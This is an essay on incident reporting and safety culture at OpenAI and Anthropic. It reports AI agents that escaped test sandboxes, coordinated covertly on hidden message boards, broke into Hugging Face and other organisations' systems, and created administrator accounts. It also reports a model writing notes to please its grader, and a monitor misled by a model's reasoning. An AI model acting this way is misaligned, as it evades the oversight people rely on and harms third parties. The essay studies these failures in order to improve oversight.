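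By 27 June the security staff had connected the alert to the message board and to agents moving through the internal network, but they still advised that the test could go on. OpenAI has not explained why. The test was designed to measure how well models hack, so hacking probably looked like a sign that it was working. The staff also seem to have had no rule for how far the agents could go before someone had to stop them.

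The day before, agents had gained administrator control of the package service, but OpenAI appears to have discovered this only on 5 July. The responders were therefore dealing with a more serious event than they knew. Many on-call engineers would probably have let the test run too, so by Reason's substitution test the fault lay mainly in the lack of a threshold.

Courtesy could still have played some part, since advising colleagues that a run need not stop causes them the least trouble. An investigator could ask whether anyone on call had wanted to stop the test, and how the researchers had reacted the last time somebody stopped a test over a false alarm.

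The failure on 5 July was different again. Responders treated the compromise as serious: they took the service offline, removed the agents' access and told the software's maker about the flaw. But OpenAI acknowledges in its report that neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He presumably meant the people leading the response, because one team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it again eight days earlier.

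The leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so they fixed only the software that someone had broken into. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but the agents still had the same reasons to make one. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. If the leaders had known about the first board, they might have asked what the agents had been telling each other and whether they would do it again.

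Nothing suggests that anyone in the July response softened or withheld what they knew. The people who knew about the board may not have been involved, or may not have realised that it was relevant. A friendlier company might have had more casual conversations between the two groups, and one of those could have been enough to pass on what was known about the board, but a shared list of open concerns would have been more reliable.

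### The break-in that nobody was watching

During the break-in itself, no employee seems to have had anything to report. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Much of this was in fairly plain English, and the agents often stated in their written reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read such reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

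Some agents objected. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. Others argued on the board against particular tactics. But OpenAI's account does not mention any agent alerting a person. Companies could train agents to do so, which would give them a new source of reports, though not always a reliable one. Anthropic now recommends something similar when its partners check a sandbox before a test. It advises them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

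OpenAI was also slow to suspect its own agents. When Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, OpenAI responded as a customer worried about its data. Before the technical report came out, The Decoder estimated that OpenAI took a week or more after the first problematic behaviour to realise its agents were involved. Counting from the team's observation in May, the delay was almost eight weeks.

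Once responders understood the danger, they moved quickly. After the alert on 19 July they began stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down the repositories that served as the message board. Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and linked the two incidents. This speed is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's security staff were generally too timid to interrupt research. But the decision to intervene was much easier in July than in June, because agents had by July taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

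### OpenAI's rules for the next warning

OpenAI's remedies mostly concern thresholds and authority, which fits this reading of what went wrong. In its technical report, the company promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan.

The first part is a set of *severity triggers* that will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company will respond at each level of severity. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the team saw in May. A team that saw them again would not have to decide whether they were important enough to report.

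The second part is *decision rights*. OpenAI intends to decide who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The published plan lists these decisions but doesn't assign them to particular people. If OpenAI does assign them, responders like the on-call staff in June should know whom to ask, and someone would have to take responsibility for resuming tests after an incident like the one in July.

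OpenAI's most specific promise is a time limit for responding to serious alerts. Automated monitors will check for signs of cheating, deception, sabotage and attempts to escape, and the most serious alerts will page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, the responders would need a reason to let the test continue. In June they apparently looked for a reason to stop it and did not find one. The change should help in a workplace where people are reluctant to upset each other, because an engineer who pauses a colleague's run is following a rule, not accusing him of carelessness. Hospitals use agreed phrases for raising concerns on the same principle.

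But the rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. That alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network. Responders could still have dismissed it as a false positive because they knew the cause and a hacking test involves hacking. The rule will work much better if an alert counts as a false positive only when no agent crossed a boundary, not whenever someone can explain the crossing.

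An AI agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of nearly 150 every half hour. OpenAI is working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

The time limit applies to alerts from monitors. OpenAI has also promised to sort and escalate what employees notice, but it has not published a deadline for that. Someone who sees something odd in a log, as the team did in May, still has to decide to mention it, and somebody else then has to decide what to do.

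### Break-ins that nobody at Anthropic noticed

Anthropic's reports, by contrast, give no sign that any employee had noticed its incidents before the company searched for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found the first three. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It began on 23 July, found suspicious records that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in all and published its findings on 30 July.

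A partner company, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew about this until the review. An employee could still have read part of a record before then and thought it looked odd. But Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally used automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished. Each of the runs involved lasted at least ten hours, and quite possibly no person had ever read their records.

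The victims had not noticed either, at least at the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered it about seven months later, in August, because it was preparing records for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Neither a gentler nor a blunter culture would have helped much here, because employees can only report what they see, and nobody seems to have been looking. The most useful report came from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which disclosed its own incident. Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI for the disclosure and urged other companies to search their own records. The praise was courteous and probably makes the next disclosure a little easier.

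Anthropic seems able to act on odd behaviour when it notices it. In February 2026 it saw one of its models, Mythos Preview, writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. This was a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded it. The company discarded three days of training and corrected the tasks responsible. That was an expensive response to behaviour that might have looked harmless, although Anthropic chose which of its successes to publish.

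Anthropic was less cautious with a later model, Mythos 5, which caused the incident that worries the company most. It had trained two versions, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed. Employees found the version trained without those tasks much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal range, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. As with GPT-4o, a company chose a popular model despite a faint warning. But nobody seems to have softened the warning about Mythos 5, and blunter wording would not have changed the small difference in test results.

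### Blameless accounts

Anthropic's first report refers to a "blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem is a review that looks for the causes of a failure without singling out people to punish. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", meaning it would not use Irregular's part in the error as an excuse to do less.

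This seems a sensible way to treat a partner whose help Anthropic needed. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review, and might have been more guarded if it had expected Anthropic to blame it in public. But the phrase describes how Anthropic meant to handle the aftermath, so it is not evidence that staff felt free to report problems beforehand.

The first report was also gentle about the models. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after more thorough work, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written, and attributed the error to its wish to publish quickly.

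That is a reasonable explanation, and waiting for certainty would have left the public uninformed for longer. Even so, the first version was more comfortable for Anthropic, since a misconfigured test is easier to fix than a reckless model. The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but people who read only the July report would still have come away with too mild an impression.

### What METR can ask Anthropic's staff

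METR may learn more about the people involved than it could at OpenAI. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can examine a wide range of records and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

This would let METR ask questions that the company's own reports leave open. Had anyone read one of these records before July, or wondered whether the tests were really offline? Who decided that checking a sample was enough, and did anybody object? If an engineer had asked to pause the tests over a vague suspicion, how would her colleagues have reacted? The last question bears most directly on whether a gentle culture helps, and nobody could answer it by searching the records.

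Even with permission to talk, an employee may hesitate to tell METR that a friend approved the tests too hastily, especially if only a few people worked on them. METR would learn more by speaking to people separately and asking each about the same events.

It is also unclear how much of what METR learns will reach the public. Its earlier reviews of Anthropic had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Information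 about who noticed a strange test record should be less commercially sensitive.

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Anthropic may not have known, because it was still widening its search of the records at about that time.

### When there are too many reports to read

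In their September 2026 article on OpenAI's disclosures, Fried and Sabin mentioned tens of thousands of incidents under review. Most may well be trivial, but someone has to find the ones that are not.

Automated monitoring is the main reason that numbers can grow so large. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan of the 481 million records picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 400 working years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and the search found no incidents beyond the four Anthropic had already found.

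A hypothetical example shows why sorting matters. Suppose a company has 20,000 reports waiting and ten reviewers who each read 20 a day. Reading them all would take 100 working days, so if the reviewers read in random order, a serious report would wait about ten weeks on average. By comparison, the break-in at Hugging Face began less than seven weeks after staff first saw the message board. If a better system put every serious report among the first 1,000, the reviewers would reach them all within five working days. If a kinder culture doubled the number of reports and nothing else changed, the average wait would double.

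This is a good argument for a company with a large backlog to put sorting first. It also fits OpenAI's experience, since people noticed the message board at least twice but nobody connected the observations in time. More reports of the same kind might only have made the important ones harder to find.

Both machines and people can make sorting mistakes. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made the situation look like a harmless simulation. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50%. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

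People made a similar mistake with flawed training tasks. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. Monitors flagged some that encouraged cheating, but Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which kept bad tasks in use longer. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and set aside more than 10% of the tasks until their owners fixed them. It has since begun to tighten the rules for dismissing a flag.

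Encouraging people to speak up still matters, partly because automated monitoring doesn't capture everything. A log may record that an agent reached the internet, but not that a manager brushed off a question about it over lunch. A person can also explain why an event is important. One clear message in May that agents were coordinating without permission, sent to someone who could stop them, would have been more useful than thousands of automated alerts.

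The people who sort reports also need to be candid. Every flag they uphold creates work for a colleague, so dismissing it is more pleasant. Anthropic has not explained why its reviewers dismissed valid flags, and workload alone may explain it. A company could test whether niceness contributes by having outsiders re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags. Niceness would be a likely cause if reviewers wrongly dismissed flags about their friends' work more often than flags about strangers' work.

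## Reporting channels and protection for staff at AI companies

OpenAI already had a written policy on raising safety concerns when some of its staff saw agents leaving each other messages in May 2026. The company has not said whether anyone on the team considered using it. Such policies are the closest thing AI companies have to aviation's protected reporting schemes, but they offer weaker protection. Staff may also pay more attention to what happens to colleagues who speak up than to a written policy.

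### OpenAI's route for a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from *AI safety concerns*, and OpenAI handles the two quite differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and leaks. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
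|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Whichever channel the employee prefers | Ordinary discussion at work |
| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| First reply | Within two business days, if possible | No deadline |
| Later news | Normally an update within 30 days | A notice when the review ends |

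OpenAI prefers to start with discussion because judging a safety concern can be "a high context endeavor" (OpenAI, 2026). This is reasonable because the people who best understand a model are usually the ones working on it. Employees who are uncomfortable with discussing a concern first can go at any time to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

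This improves on the previous version, in which OpenAI (2024) told staff to take concerns about a launch to the team responsible for that launch.

How much the new route helps depends on why a warning failed. Suppose the engineer who found that a model had copied its test answers goes to Compliance. If the executives approving the launch think the score is real, the review should discover that they lack important information, and somebody will tell them. If they know the score is false and want to launch anyway, the reviewers could conclude that the right people made an informed decision and end the review. The process might have helped in July 2026, when the leaders responding to the compromised package service did not know about the agents' message board. It would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the people in charge had heard the testers' doubts and overruled them.

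The engineer could get a formal investigation by reporting misconduct, which includes intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies. But she would have to accuse her colleague of breaking the rules on purpose, when she may only want the launch delayed. Someone who likes her colleagues will tend to choose the weaker process. That process also has no deadline, so it may not finish in time if the launch is the next day.

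### "Thoughtfully, constructively"

OpenAI expects staff to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". This could be good advice, since a report that sets out the evidence and proposes a next step is more useful than an angry one. But it could also pressure people to soften bad news, because staff in a workplace that values niceness may take "constructive" to mean "pleasant".

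OpenAI's policy protects staff who report concerns in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that something needs attention. On paper, then, a rude but honest report is as safe as a polite one. Managers must listen, pass concerns on promptly and help staff who are unsure feel safe. The policy also counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation, which matters in a gentle workplace because people there are more likely to punish a colleague by being cold to her than by having her dismissed.

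In a less reassuring passage, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, but the decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update could probably have passed that test, and a tester who followed the advice might have dropped the matter.

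OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Companies need this kind of exception, because otherwise an employee who performs poorly could avoid criticism by raising a concern. But a manager could also use it to rate an engineer as difficult because of how she raised a valid concern.

OpenAI could remove most of the ambiguity by adding that blunt or clumsy reports receive the same protection. It could also check how the policy works in practice by comparing the later performance reviews and promotions of people who raised valid concerns politely with those of people who raised them bluntly. If the blunt people did worse, their colleagues would soon learn to soften their reports despite the policy.

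### What other companies publish, and whether staff trust it

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports people who raise concerns at leading AI companies, called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any of these companies had published, in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Anthropic had published a narrower policy, which covered breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

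An unpublished policy may still be a good one. But outsiders can't check it, and people choosing between employers can't compare it with others.

AIWI found several remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. The policy does not establish that its promise of no retaliation is legally binding beyond what the law already requires. It does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives, or how an employee can appeal. It also does not commit OpenAI to publishing how many people use the system or what happens to their concerns. AIWI praised the new deadlines for replying to staff, but OpenAI lists them under misconduct and does not extend them to safety concerns.

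There is little survey evidence on whether staff know about these channels and trust them. In interviews that whistleblowing advocates described in 2025, many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, not dismissal. People who agree to talk to whistleblowing advocates may be more worried than most, so these interviews do not show how common such fears are.

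AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers report internally first. About three-quarters of award recipients in the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem internally. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside. AIWI's advice may still be sound, but it means an engineer with a vague worry has to consider hiring a lawyer before she mentions it, which will deter many people from speaking up.

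### Blameless reviews and launch decisions

Software companies have another way to make candour safer, the blameless postmortem, or *blameless review*, that Anthropic mentioned in its first incident report. John Allspaw popularized it in 2012 while he was an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy. He drew on the work of Sidney Dekker, whose ideas Mersey Care later put into practice. After an outage, a typical review goes like this:

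1. Somebody writes a timeline of the failure from logs and messages.
2. The people involved describe what they saw, what they did and what they expected to happen, with a promise that nobody will punish them for it.
3. The group works out why each action seemed sensible at the time, and what made the mistake easy to make or hard to notice.
4. They agree on repairs, and a named person takes charge of each one.
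5. The company shares the document so that other teams can learn from it.

This works well when an engineer types the wrong command and takes down a website. She didn't mean to, she knows more than anyone about how it happened, and the company can fix the tool that let her do it. Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests were a similar failure.

A launch decision is harder to review in this way because somebody with authority chose to go ahead, often after weighing a known warning against a deadline. The review may still find useful causes, such as a missing test for sycophancy. But if the real cause was that an executive cared more about user numbers than about the testers' doubts, the fix is to change the executive's priorities or give the decision to someone else. A junior engineer will find it hard to write that down in a meeting the executive attends, and a polite group may settle for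 writing that communication could have been better.

A promise of no punishment can also protect the wrong person. The person who needs to feel safe after an outage is usually the one who made the mistake, but after a bad launch, the testers who objected need protection more than the executive who overruled them. A just culture accounts for this by excusing an executive who misjudged honest evidence but not one who knowingly ignored a safety rule.

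A company could handle such cases by recording, before each launch, who made the decision, what evidence they had, and who disagreed. Reviewers would then rely less on memory to reconstruct anyone's motives. Reviewing a sample of launches that went well would also help. Companies usually hold these reviews after something breaks, so a reckless launch that causes no trouble may never get one. Marx similarly criticized hospitals that ignored bad choices when nobody was hurt.

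### Legal protection in California and the European Union

A company can't remove legal protections by changing its own policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids the developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. As signed in 2025, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to specified people within the company. The report must concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

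Both limits could exclude the engineer, because her job may not be safety and a model that cheats on a test the day before launch may fall far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI seems less restrictive about who can report. AIWI noted that the company lets every employee use its anonymous channel for these concerns.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. According to AIWI, companies must send monthly progress updates to people who use it, tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, and remind staff of their rights every year. OpenAI promises none of these in its policy, though it may do them in practice. The monthly update is the most relevant to reporting, since hospital staff who heard what came of errors seemed more inclined to report them.

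Other US protections for whistleblowers are patchy. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial markets, does not protect people who report only within their company. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill the gaps, but it had not passed by January 2026. OpenAI encourages employees to raise concerns internally first, but those who do may have less legal protection than those who go straight to a regulator.

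European law covers more people. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that act. In its policy's appendix for Europe, OpenAI lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those it protects. It also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity without explicit consent unless the law requires it, which the main policy does not promise.

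The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if earlier reports led to no action or the public faces imminent danger. But it protects reports about possible breaches of EU law, so it would not clearly cover an engineer who reports that their company is doing something unwise but legal.

### Deadlines for telling the public

Companies must also report incidents to governments. Under SB 53 as signed, a developer has 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

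Many strange events fall outside these categories. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. Outsiders revealed the incident before OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing.

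OpenAI responded in September with the framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams sort the cases into three groups. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. Legal or security concerns can also delay the details.

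The framework should encourage reporting in one respect, because an employee who flags something can see the result published within a few weeks. Someone who thinks an incident should be published but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. This right of appeal is clearer than what the concerns policy offers, although the final decision stays inside the company. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can keep an incident to itself.

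Publication could also make some people hesitate to report, since someone willing to flag a colleague's failed test to a safety team may not want to help put it in the news, even if OpenAI names only the model. Reviewers could reduce this risk by searching logs for similar cases themselves.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

The modern policies grew partly out of a 2024 dispute. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

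Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Altman's answer may be true, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. This could happen at a very friendly company too, because departing staff would still have money at stake.

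In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to support open criticism, to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous reporting line. The company has since partly met these requests, but it runs the line itself, and its policy still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

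Some people who left OpenAI that year had already spoken up. When Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment in May, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered that OpenAI was willing to delay releases that fell short of its safety standards. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff working on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. These complaints are mainly about losing arguments, which a more candid culture would not necessarily have prevented.

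### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's promises faced their most serious recent test in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October, reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

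The researchers gave a very different account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, summarizes their joint letter and separate statements:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
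- Wang, a programme manager, said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
- Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

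The three denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. In their letter, they described the dismissals as "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". On 9 October OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not detail what each person had done.

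Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the researchers knowingly broke important confidentiality rules, OpenAI could discipline them under a just culture, even though they worked on safety. If Korbak only did what his job required, dismissing him would seriously breach the company's promise not to retaliate.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on the answer. A just culture works only if people can tell where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. OpenAI has announced that three people crossed that line but has not publicly explained where it was. The company may have good reasons, including the researchers' privacy. But someone who now has to brief METR may decide it is safest to send as little as possible. Wang drew a stronger conclusion, that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

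OpenAI's written policy offers little reassurance to employees who talk to outside evaluators such as METR. It protects good-faith reports to government bodies, but METR is a private non-profit. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so these employees need to know what the company has authorised. OpenAI could help by giving employees who work with METR a written list of what they may share, and by naming someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day. It could also let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and state publicly whether raising safety concerns played any part in the dismissals.

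### A resignation and anonymous fears

Two days after the story of the dismissals broke, news spread that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also left. In *The Atlantic*, he explained why he had resigned. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. "But as the company sprints from one launch to the next," he wrote, it was failing to take enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A week later, he told Simon that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

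Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules on severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to a Chinese-language summary of the essay on ifeng. He argued that releasing products and fixing them afterwards guarantees regular failures, and that these failures grow larger as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk.

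His essay ends by saying that companies must remember how to treat people well before they can teach a superintelligent machine to do so. His complaint was mainly about how much risk the company takes with everyone else, rather than about the need for a gentler workplace. Colleagues who are considerate to each other can still launch too early.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved a new version of Astra that had failed the company's own safety tests, which is some evidence for the last claim.

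Many online commenters attacked Robinson's motives instead. Some suggested that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own. Knowing an author's financial interests is useful but, as one defender replied, accusing people of hypocrisy will mostly make others keep quiet.

By late November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were telling journalists about their fears. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or felt that they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

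OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

If executives have lost touch, one cause could be that managers soften bad news as they pass it up. But the leaders of both companies have publicly warned about the same risks, so they have heard the general message. They may have heard the details too and reached a different judgement. Mills also describes open debates inside the companies about whether to train new models at all, which suggests that staff are not too afraid or too polite to raise the subject. Employees may still be reluctant to report that a colleague's test went wrong.

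### How gentle are these companies?

There are few first-hand accounts of how people at AI companies treat each other. Most of the public ones concern OpenAI, and they conflict. The three dismissed researchers wrote that the company had valued speaking freely and disagreeing openly, and that their dismissals put this at risk. OpenAI also calls debate essential to its culture. But Korbak recounts that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and Kokotajlo said people like him were marginalized. All of these accounts could be accurate, because a workplace can be frank in technical arguments and harsh about confidentiality.

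Mills reports anonymous fears from Anthropic staff, from which we can learn a good deal about their worries but very little about their manners. There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nobody could rank these companies from gentle to blunt on this evidence, let alone check whether the gentler ones receive more reports.

The evidence is also skewed towards people who were willing to speak up. Someone who resigns in protest or signs an open letter has already decided to upset former colleagues. An engineer who leaves a worrying result out of her summary because her friend has worked hard on the launch will probably not write an essay about it, and may not remember it as a decision.
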